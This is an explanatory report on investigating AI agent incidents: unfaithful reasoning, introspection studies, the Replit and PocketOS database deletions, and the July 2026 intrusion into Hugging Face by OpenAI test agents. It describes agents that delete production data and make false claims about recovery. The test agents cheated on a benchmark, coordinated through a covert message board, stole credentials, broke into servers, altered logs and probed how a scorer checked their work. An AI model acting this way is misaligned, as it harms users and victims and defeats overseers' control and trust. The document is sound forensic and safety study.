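An agent may make a correct judgment in its reasoning and then act against it. *SEAM* (2026) tested web agents on tasks where a fact about a person made a later confirmation harmful, and paired each task with a nearly identical harmless one. When asked whether to proceed, agents using written reasoning answered "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. Yet during the tasks, agents often confirmed the harmful action. In one example, an agent noted a potential safety issue in its reasoning, confirmed anyway, and reported success without telling the user about it.

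*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that probes could still detect safety information in the model's internal states while it was choosing an action, so the model had not simply lost the information. Swapping internal states between matched cases could change the model's stated judgment without a corresponding change in what it did. The hidden-state probes for injected instructions, described earlier, showed a similar gap between what a model represents internally and how it acts.

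If the reasoning at step 5 had included the words "this new account is unverified", the investigator could largely rule out that the main agent had overlooked the problem. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the error would be in decision-making rather than observation. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) separates the same two failures in agents that manage stock. Such an agent may correctly state that demand has shifted and still place the wrong order.

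Asking the agent afterwards whether it is safe to accept unverified bank details would show much less. A correct answer would mean the model can state the rule when asked, which *SEAM*'s agents could also do.

An agent's final message can be just as misleading. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found runs that read like safe refusals although the agent had already damaged the system's data. This occurred in only one of 16 damaging runs by two further models, so it may be specific to certain models rather than the general pattern the researchers had expected. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), a pilot study, warns that companies could use such written refusals as evidence that they had taken proper care.

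Pressure to finish a task can also change how an agent uses explanations. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents under little pressure tend to cite rules as reasons for what they do, while agents under more pressure tend to justify what they have already chosen. Both kinds of explanation are fluent, so an investigator should check whether the agent faced deadlines or repeated failures before it wrote the explanation.

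### What models can report about their internal states

There is some evidence that models have access to their earlier internal states, so the case against self-explanations may be incomplete. Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's internal activity and asking the model about it.

Lindsey isolated the pattern for a concept, such as capital letters, by recording the model's activity on a text in capitals and subtracting its activity on a control text. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes did so before the concept had affected their output, so in those cases they could not have inferred it from their own words.

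In another experiment, closer to an investigator's situation, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked about it. The model normally described the word as an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was evidently using its earlier internal states to judge whether the word was its own. But its claim of intent was false, because it had not chosen the word.

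*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model can carry a signal of an injected concept without reporting it in its answer. When asked whether someone had injected a concept earlier, the model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not anyone had. After the researchers added an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, it detected 39.9% of the injections, with only 0.6% more false alarms. An investigator may therefore learn very little from a "no" to a simple question.

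*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the wider evidence as mixed. In one line of work, a model seemed to have information about itself that its behaviour alone did not reveal, but a study of models' judgments about their own linguistic knowledge suggested otherwise. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and warns that models may invent details even when they correctly detect a concept. Detecting a single concept is also much simpler than explaining why an agent trusted a summary 20 steps earlier.

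### Replit's agent and the lost database

The Replit incident of July 2025 shows that an agent's explanation of its own actions can contain a checkable error. Jason Lemkin, a software investor and Replit customer, asked the agent why it had deleted his production database during a change freeze. It replied that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results. It also told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin posted the exchange publicly, then reported that he had tried the rollback and it had worked.

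Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. This change addressed the sharing of a database between development and production. The agent's claim that it had panicked did not identify that problem.

The claim about recovery was false, and a customer who believed it might have given up on the data. The claim about panic is harder to assess, because the log could show that the agent had received empty results before the deletion, but not that anything like panic had followed. The same model made both claims in the same confident tone, and the one Lemkin could test was false, which is a reason to be careful with the other.

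### The PocketOS "confession"

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. The company recovered its data two days later. Press accounts differ on details, and Mallett's wrongly describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, which was another company's product.

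The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. Crane said the agent "produced a written confession enumerating the specific safety rules it had violated". The widely quoted passage includes the statements "you never asked me to delete anything" and "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch".

Each part of the explanation needs a different check. Crane's instructions to the agent would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and the log would show whether the agent had met a credential error shortly beforehand. If it had, the explanation would be plausible, but a model reading the log afterwards could easily have produced the same explanation. An ablation or reruns without the credential error would be better evidence of whether the error led to the deletion.

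The list of broken rules doesn't show that the agent considered them before the deletion and chose to ignore them, because an agent can list rules that are in its context simply by reading them. The investigator would need the model request from the deletion step to establish even that the rules were available to the agent at the time.

Crane did not treat the confession as the whole explanation. He blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards, and said the incident was not about "one bad agent or one bad API".

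### A working rule

Written reasoning can suggest which input to test, and sometimes whether the agent had noticed a problem. A self-explanation can suggest where to look, but it should not count as independent evidence of motive. For the payment case, the rule works out like this:

| Text from the agent | What it can suggest | What must corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before step 5: "the summary gives a new account" | The summary led to the payee change | The model request at step 5, and reruns with a different summary |
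| Reasoning before step 5: "this account is unverified" | The main agent had registered the problem | The timing and full text of the reasoning, and the rules in its context |
| Later explanation: "I ignored the payment policy" | A payment policy may have applied | The policy, and proof that it was in the context at step 5 |
| Later explanation: "the payment cannot be recalled" | Someone should ask the bank at once | The bank's answer |

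Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose other evidence makes it an even bet that the planted sentence influenced the sub-agent's summary, but the sub-agent's reasoning does not mention the new account. Suppose also that the model never mentions a new account that had no influence on it. If it mentions real influences 25% of the time, the silence lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to 43%:

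0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

If the model mentions real influences 90% of the time, the same omission lowers the probability to 9%. The hint studies found mention rates near both figures, so the investigator needs a rate for this model and this kind of input. The reruns can provide a rough estimate. If the sub-agent's reasoning mentioned the new account in only 4 of the 17 reruns that paid the wrong account with the planted sentence present, its omission in the original run would be weak evidence against the sentence's influence.

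If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor had no influence. The evidence is even weaker if the provider returned only a summary of the reasoning, if training had penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, or if the step was as simple as copying a number.

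## What can outside records show that the agent's own log cannot?

If an agent reports that a payment cannot be recalled, the company can check with the bank, which keeps its own records. These are counterparty records, meaning records held by a system or organisation that the agent acted on and that whoever runs the agent does not control. They can fill gaps in the agent's log or contradict it. Contradictions matter most if the company has a reason to edit the log, or if the agent had permission to change it. The accounting software in the payment case is not a counterparty, because the same company runs it.

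### The kinds of record

The periods in the last column are typical ones. They vary with the holder's settings and with what the customer pays for.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can prove | How soon it may vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server and API logs | The site or service the agent used | A request arrived at a certain time from a certain network address | Often days or weeks |
| Cloud audit trail | The cloud provider and its customer | Which credential performed which operation | 90 days in Amazon's default history |
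| Mail headers and delivery logs | The sender's and recipient's mail providers | Which servers handled a message, and when | Headers last as long as the message, delivery logs often one to three months |
| Bank and payment records | Banks and payment processors | The amount, the accounts and the login that gave the order | Usually years, because the law requires it |
| Code repository history | The hosting company and anyone with a copy | The exact content of each change | Indefinitely, unless someone rewrites it, but the log of uploads may last only days |
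| Identity provider logs | The company that manages logins | When an account logged in, from where and to which application | 7 to 30 days in Microsoft's standard plans |
| Malware-scanning archive | The scanning service | A particular file existed by a certain date | Often years, but only if someone submitted the file |

Each kind of outside record has its own limits. A web server's log often contains the page's address but not the contents of a submitted form, so it might show that an agent placed an order without showing what it ordered. Amazon's default cloud history leaves out most reads of stored files. In a code repository, the name and date on a change come from the author's computer, and an agent can set both to anything, so the hosting company's upload log is better evidence of who made the change.

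Each mail server that handles a message adds a line to its header, but a sender can forge the earliest lines, so an investigator starts from the line the recipient's own server added. A message with genuine headers can still be harmful. Darktrace's *Testing a prompt injection attack against an enterprise AI agent* describes a test email that passed all the validation checks even though it contained hidden instructions for an AI agent. Darktrace's filter caught it because the text looked like instructions for a machine and the sender had never written to the recipient.

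Malware-scanning services identify files by their hash, a short code computed from the contents. If someone submitted the fraudster's attachment to one of these services, the investigator may be able to get a copy after the original is gone. The next section describes files from the July 2026 intrusion that the security company HiddenLayer recovered.

Investigators should ask for login and upload logs first, because these can be gone within a week. Investigators often have no right to see a counterparty's records, but they can ask the counterparty not to delete them.

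### Matching the two sides

The investigator compares the agent's log with the outside records in five steps:

1. **List the claimed actions.** Take every tool call that should have left a trace elsewhere, including those that the log marks as failed.
2. **Choose shared keys.** A request identifier is best because it belongs to a single action. A file hash or a combination of amount and account number is nearly as good. A credential or network address narrows the search, but many actions may share it.
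3. **Correct the clocks.** Use a few actions that both sides clearly recorded to measure the difference.
4. **Join the records.** Pair the entries whose keys agree and whose corrected times fit, starting with the strongest keys.
5. **Study what is left over on each side.**

The investigator should ask the counterparty for a record of every action taken with the credential during the period, because a request limited to the actions in the agent's log cannot reveal unlogged ones.

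To measure the clock difference, suppose the agent's log has a call that starts at time s and ends at time e, and the counterparty recorded its arrival at time c. The counterparty's clock is then ahead of the agent's by an amount in this range:

c − e ≤ difference ≤ c − s

The investigator has to match these calls by identifier or content, because matching them by time would assume the time difference the investigator is trying to measure. The counterparty's timestamp must also show when the request arrived. Banks often record a later time, when the money moved, and using that would make the difference look much too large. A difference of a whole number of hours is probably due to time zones.

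An event that appears only in the outside records suggests that the agent did something its log omits. But another person or program may have used the same credential, or software between the agent and the counterparty may have acted automatically. An entry that appears only in the agent's log suggests that the action failed or never happened. The counterparty may also not record that kind of event, so it helps to check whether the counterparty's log contains similar events from the same day.

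### The payment case with a clock error

Suppose the investigator obtains the mail server's and bank's records for the invented case. All the times are on the same Friday.

| Event | Agent's log | Agent's time plus 90 seconds | Outside record | Shared key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent downloads the attachment (step 3) | 10:02:05 | 10:03:35 | Mail server, 10:03:36 | Message identifier and file hash |
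| Main agent changes the payee (step 5) | 10:03:40 | 10:05:10 | None expected from the mail server or bank | None |
| Payment of 1 euro to the account ending in 4471 | Absent | | Bank, 10:05:32 | Account number and login |
| Payment of 48,200 euros to the same account (step 6) | 10:04:40 | 10:06:10 | Bank, 10:06:11 | Payment reference |

Both matched calls took two seconds. The download ended at 10:02:07 by the agent's clock, so the mail server's clock was between 89 and 91 seconds ahead. The payment gives the same range for the bank's clock. Since the mail server and the bank keep time independently, the agent's clock is probably wrong.

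The correction changes the order of events. The 1-euro payment came 22 seconds after the payee change and 38 seconds before the main payment, which looks more like a test of the new account than the start of a second theft. It might have looked like a second theft under the uncorrected times, which put it 52 seconds after the main payment.

The bank's record does not show who ordered the test payment. The accounting software might send 1 euro to every new payee automatically, the main agent might have sent it through a tool that the logging missed, or an employee might have used the same login. The accounting software's log could confirm the first explanation. If the main agent sent the payment, its next model request should contain the result. That finding would also change the explanation of why the agent acted, because an agent that tests a new account has presumably recognized that the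 account is new.

Now suppose the main agent's log also showed an email, marked as sent, that asked the supplier to confirm the account, but the mail server had no record of sending it. The investigator would learn that a safeguard shown in the log had never operated.

If the company had lost its copy of the attachment, the mail server could supply another, and the file hash would show that it was the same file. But the mail server recorded only the download, so proving that the planted sentence reached the model would still require the sub-agent's model request.

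### When an agent looks like its user

Outside records rarely contain the prompt or anything about motive. The bank's entry for the 48,200 euros would be the same if the purchasing manager had typed in the payment. Similarly, in an intrusion, an attacker's commands may appear in the logs as the activity of a legitimate service account, according to Elastic, a security software company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that Hugging Face's records showed an autonomous agent at work in July 2026, but OpenAI had to say whose models were involved.

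Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have been fighting over this problem in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser, but any program can send any string. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon put up a barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Kaba also demanded that Perplexity preserve documents related to the dispute.

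Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human's. Amazon had evidently recognised Comet at least once, since it tried to block Comet, and Kaba complained in a letter about the cost of tracing and investigating the activity. But recognising a product's traffic in general is easier than establishing whether a person or an agent placed a particular disputed order.

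In November 2024, according to Kaba, Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon's records of those orders would have pointed to Perplexity but not to the customer who wanted the goods.

A district court barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the appeals ruling depended on the path of the requests. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court held that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Perplexity had declined to use a string that would have identified the assistant.

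With this design, Amazon's log shows the customer's browser and login, while the screenshots and instructions pass through Perplexity's servers. An investigator reconstructing a disputed purchase would need both sets of records, and probably the browser's history too. The legal finding that the user accessed the site doesn't establish who chose the product.

The court kept its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. The amended complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking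 law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

### Signed agent requests

A site could identify agents more reliably if they signed their requests. Web Bot Auth is a proposed way of doing this. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the protocol in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. As of September 2026 it was still a working draft. In outline, it works like this:

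1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the other on its website.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request, and adds a header called Signature-Agent that names the operator's site.
3. The receiving server fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts or used a different private key.

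The software developer Simon Willison captured a request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in which the user-agent string named Chrome, but the Signature-Agent header named chatgpt.com. The request's signature covered that header, the site's address, the type of request and the path of the page. It also included a creation time and expired an hour later.

A server that stores these fields has good evidence that a request came from software holding OpenAI's key. It should also store the public key, because the operator may replace it. The signature in Willison's example did not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the amount of an order, so it would not help if the customer and the shop later disagreed about the amount.

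A signature also does not identify the person behind the request. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and the access as "intermediary", which means end users can control the agent. An investigator would still have to ask OpenAI which user and which run produced the request.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members of the company's "signed agents" category. Many other agents do not sign their requests, so an unsigned request may still have come from an agent.

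### Inferring an agent from its traces

An attacker's agent won't identify itself, so defenders have to infer its presence from what it did. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, infers that an agent was involved in an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into a marimo notebook, a tool for running Python code in a browser, and copied two cloud credentials. The attacker used these to get a login key for a second server, then opened eight sessions there within 113 seconds and copied an internal database.

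Clark accepts that a script could have had this speed and argues that a language-model agent composed the commands as it went. The evidence consists of four signs:

- The attacker copied a table called "credential", although nothing on the server identified the application that the database belonged to.
- One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do".
- The commands suited a program reading the results, with separators between outputs and limits on their length.
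- Later commands used values from earlier results, such as a password that the attacker had just read from a file.

The first sign is weaker than Clark suggests. Eight seconds before copying the "credential" table, the attacker ran a query that lists the database's tables, and so didn't need to guess its name. An agent could have picked that table from the list, but so could a person or a script that searches for promising names.

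Clark argues that no human could have left the comment while working from six network addresses at "sub-second cadence". But the commands quoted in the report are 8 to 22 seconds apart, which someone pasting prepared blocks could manage. The attacker was also using a relay service that spread connections over many addresses regardless of who was typing.

For the third sign, Clark lists five formatting habits and concedes that any one could appear in a human's script, but treats all five together as decisive. The habits are unlikely to be independent, because someone who writes commands for a program to read has a reason to adopt several at once. If each appeared in 20% of human-written scripts, all five would appear together in only 0.03% assuming independence (0.2⁵), but in 20% if they always went together. A script that a model wrote the day before would probably show all five too.

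The best evidence that the commands were composed live is that they reused earlier results. The first database query with the stolen password came 13 seconds after the command that read the password file. Clark acknowledges that a script with enough parsing logic could do the same.

Some of the reported times are also wrong. Clark describes a "four-minute gap" between the theft of the cloud credentials and their first use, but the report's own timeline puts it at 62 minutes. The attack took about 69 minutes, although the summary gives less than an hour. The longer gap matters because it left plenty of time for a person to look through the credentials and decide what to do next.

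A language model probably wrote the commands, and may well have chosen them in real time on the second server. The traces are much weaker evidence that it worked without a person, and they do not show which model it was or what instructions it had. Elastic advises using similar behavioural signs as context alongside other evidence, which seems right.

A response to an unexpected error would be more convincing. CyberScoop describes a later case from Sysdig in which an attacker's first attempt to install a backdoor failed. Within 31 seconds, the attacker switched to a different programming method and tried again. A prepared script could do this only if its author had foreseen the error, and a person would struggle to diagnose it and rewrite the code so quickly. Even so, a person was heavily involved in that attack.

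## How was the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face reconstructed?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and OpenAI had not yet noticed its agents' attack. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face, OpenAI, a team from two research groups, and the security company HiddenLayer have since published reconstructions based on different records. The reconstructions agree on most events but differ on how many agents took part and what the agents' goal was.

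### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

By 16 July, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face knew that the attack had started with a malicious dataset, which made one of its data-processing servers run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers) over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and attributed them to "an autonomous AI agent system" working through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computers for running code).

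Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's models, whose safeguards the company had deliberately reduced for a test.

### A log from somebody else's sandbox

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a much longer timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. Much of the evidence came from a third party's sandbox, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. The agents had taken it over and used it as their base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox.

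These logs contained the commands the agents had sent. Hugging Face matched them to its own platform logs, using a procedure much like the one described earlier, and recovered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The sandbox logs also included submissions to an evaluation, which would have been a strong hint that the attacker was taking a test.

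The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so Hugging Face had to decode it to see the extent of the theft. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company recovered after decoding.

The figure of 17,600 includes the agents' actions on the outside sandbox as well as those inside Hugging Face. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the actions happened on 9 and 10 July, before the first successful exploit against Hugging Face's servers on the 11th. The 11th was by far the busiest day, with 7,677 actions. The total is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only part of the sandbox's logs.

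### How OpenAI found its own part

OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion while investigating an attack on its own infrastructure. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit known software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face. The attack on OpenAI had not contributed to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but without it OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the connection.

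On 20 July, three details matched:

- **Credentials.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack.
- **A hostname.** The name of OpenAI's internal package server, Artifactory, appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An outside account.** Both companies had found the same account on that outside service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

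These matches vary in strength. The login for the outside account was already public before the agents used it, so an unrelated attacker could have used it too. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used were also public. The hostname is stronger evidence, because a stranger would have had little reason to involve a server inside OpenAI's research network. Together, the three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

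Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Security Affairs' summary of Reuters reporting puts their first conversation about the breach on or around 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, and Willison's notes on a talk OpenAI gave in August list the contact under 16 July. The accounts may define first contact differently, because OpenAI says it first got in touch as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

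### Six days at OpenAI

Neither company's logs showed why the agents had done it. The best evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because they needed AI agents to read most of the material. The next section covers the errors those agents made.

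The reconstruction relied on two main sources. One was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The other was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in the storage of Artifactory, the server from which they downloaded software packages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all shared this server.

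The copy held about 20 million files and directories. Wijk and colleagues kept the 1.2 million whose names began with the prefix the agents used for messages. Most were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them left about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and enough unclassified entries to bring the total above 70,000.

To connect the two sources, the team searched the transcripts for the action that wrote a message and the agents that later read it. These matches supplied the "wrote" and "read" links in the graphs described earlier, and let the team follow a discovery from one agent to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received assignments that could be traced to a single coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

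They also used tracing to check for missing transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the author of each, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had found every author, a sample of 100 could not have ruled out that about 3% of the messages came from agents whose transcripts they lacked.

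The third visit corrected a mistake from the first two, for which OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts. The team had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name. That agent was the coordinator in the sample of 30 runs, so the team had overlooked one of the most important participants.

### Files left in public

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) used no private records. During the attack, the agents stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories. HiddenLayer found two of these repositories through its monitoring, listed 544 files and retrieved 510. Hugging Face had also sent the files to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, where subscribers can still get them.

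The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. That is about 8% of the period in Hugging Face's timeline, but it includes the hours when the agents gained control of whole clusters. The recovered files include programs, command output and material copied from Hugging Face. They contain nothing on how the agents first got in, and many are encrypted. HiddenLayer accepts that examining the files cannot prove who made them, and bases its confidence on having collected them itself.

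*Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* describes how someone without a security background later gave a coding agent a rough prompt and, after about a day, had found a fairly large amount of material that was still public. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* investigated a public repository that had automatically captured some of the agents' malicious code. Its writers also found exposed keys and worked with Hugging Face to remove them. The post cautions that its conclusions about the agents' motives are more subjective than the rest.

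### The causal chain

Put together, the accounts give the following chain:

| Link | Main evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible test tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | Transcripts and written reasoning | Wijk and colleagues; OpenAI for similar tasks in May |
| The search led agents to an unplanned message channel | Transcripts and the copied message board | Wijk and colleagues; OpenAI |
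| An agent found Hugging Face credentials and shared them | Transcripts and messages | Wijk and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Agents used the credentials and a malicious dataset to get data from Hugging Face's servers, then ran commands on them | Platform logs, sandbox logs and transcripts | Hugging Face; OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents spread to other clusters and took private data | Platform logs, transcripts and recovered files | Hugging Face; OpenAI; HiddenLayer |

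The later links are better supported than the first, because the victim's and the attackers' records describe the same events. The first link depends mostly on what the agents wrote.

An ExploitGym task asks the agent to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a specified vulnerability in a target program. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited that way, which they did not intend. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been assigned one of these targets. OpenAI describes a similar case from May, in which an agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory.

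An impossible task was evidently not enough on its own to make an agent use the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 agents would have had an impossible one, but only about 1,200 used the board. Measuring the effect of impossible tasks would require comparing agents that had them with agents that had possible ones. The transcripts don't allow that comparison because OpenAI selected them for contact with the board or signs of the intrusion. Rerunning the agents on solvable tasks was not an option either, because about 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

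The research model's training may also help explain the intrusion. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During part of that training, the model could reach an earlier message board and, unintentionally, the internet through Artifactory, so it may have learned to look for such things. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the training would be a system factor, while the impossible task and the shared server were contextual factors. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training because it was outside their agreed scope.

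The message board connected the other links in the chain. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. OpenAI's report seems to describe the same event and adds that there were 14 credentials, taken from a public dataset on Hugging Face. Early the next day, 38148c found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return data they should have kept private. After another agent reproduced this and posted the method, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, a different agent ran the first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

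One agent made both early discoveries, so the first data leak might have happened even without the board, but an attack on the scale that followed probably would not have.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

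The two companies' accounts of the source code appear to conflict. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change to it that triggered an automatic test, and that the proposal was then closed and the branch deleted. Both could be right if the review covered only what remained afterwards.

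### One agent became about 700

Hugging Face refers to "the agent" throughout its timeline, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, each in a separate run with its own task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

Hugging Face's account is understandable given its records. The agents shared an outside sandbox, credentials and tools, so hundreds of them could look like one attacker in those records. Only the transcripts showed where each run began and ended.

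HiddenLayer had noticed signs of this but could not explain them. The files contained at least three separate versions of the same login procedure, and one exploit had hit six copies of the same service within six minutes, with identical results. HiddenLayer described an attacker with "immense capability but with limited memory and no coherent strategy". Its possible explanations included several models working in parallel and sandboxes that reset between runs. The transcripts support both, showing that hundreds of agents were duplicating one another's work and that resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state.

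The agents had some organisation. They assigned tasks, claimed ownership of shared tools and vetoed one another's plans, although this sometimes broke down into conflict. According to Wijk and colleagues, the written reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". This reasoning is the best available evidence of why they joined, but it has the usual weaknesses of written reasoning.

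### From stealing solutions to studying the scorer

The accounts of the motive also changed. In July, Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI's August report likewise describes agents looking for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

They argue that solutions would have been of little use to the agents. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which gave them the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to learn how this check worked from records of other ExploitGym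 runs on Hugging Face.

Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to get past the check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. If that is right, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

HiddenLayer's files fit this explanation fairly well. One contained material from an earlier agent's evaluation, including feedback from the program that had checked the agent's work. A later tool searched the cluster for the names of the benchmark and of the group that publishes its grading service. But HiddenLayer does not claim to know the motive, and other tools in the collection did far more than either purpose required. Agents also downloaded private CyberGym archives, possibly for the solutions, the grading code or both. There is no reason to expect 700 agents to share a single motive, and Wijk and colleagues say only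 that learning about the scorer seems to have been the more important one.

### Where the records run out

OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for particular terms. It found the first 285 or so by looking for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. The later set of 1,196, which overlaps with the first, contains runs that mentioned the address of the main message board. Agents also used other channels, including an earlier board on the same server and files on outside services, and an agent that communicated only through those could be missing from both sets. Wijk and colleagues believe these other channels carried a small minority of the messages.

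The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The team developed its own method to estimate them and checked it against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The estimates are probably good enough to show which project dominated on a given afternoon, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first when their actions were minutes apart.

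Most transcripts are also missing a small part of the run, partly because resets erased recent history. Allowing for these gaps, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had altered some recorded tool calls, apparently as small tests. More extensive tampering would have been harder to detect, so the team could not rule it out.

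The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the server about a week earlier and could have changed or deleted messages in the meantime. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to do this, but their transcripts end on 13 July. They consider major changes unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

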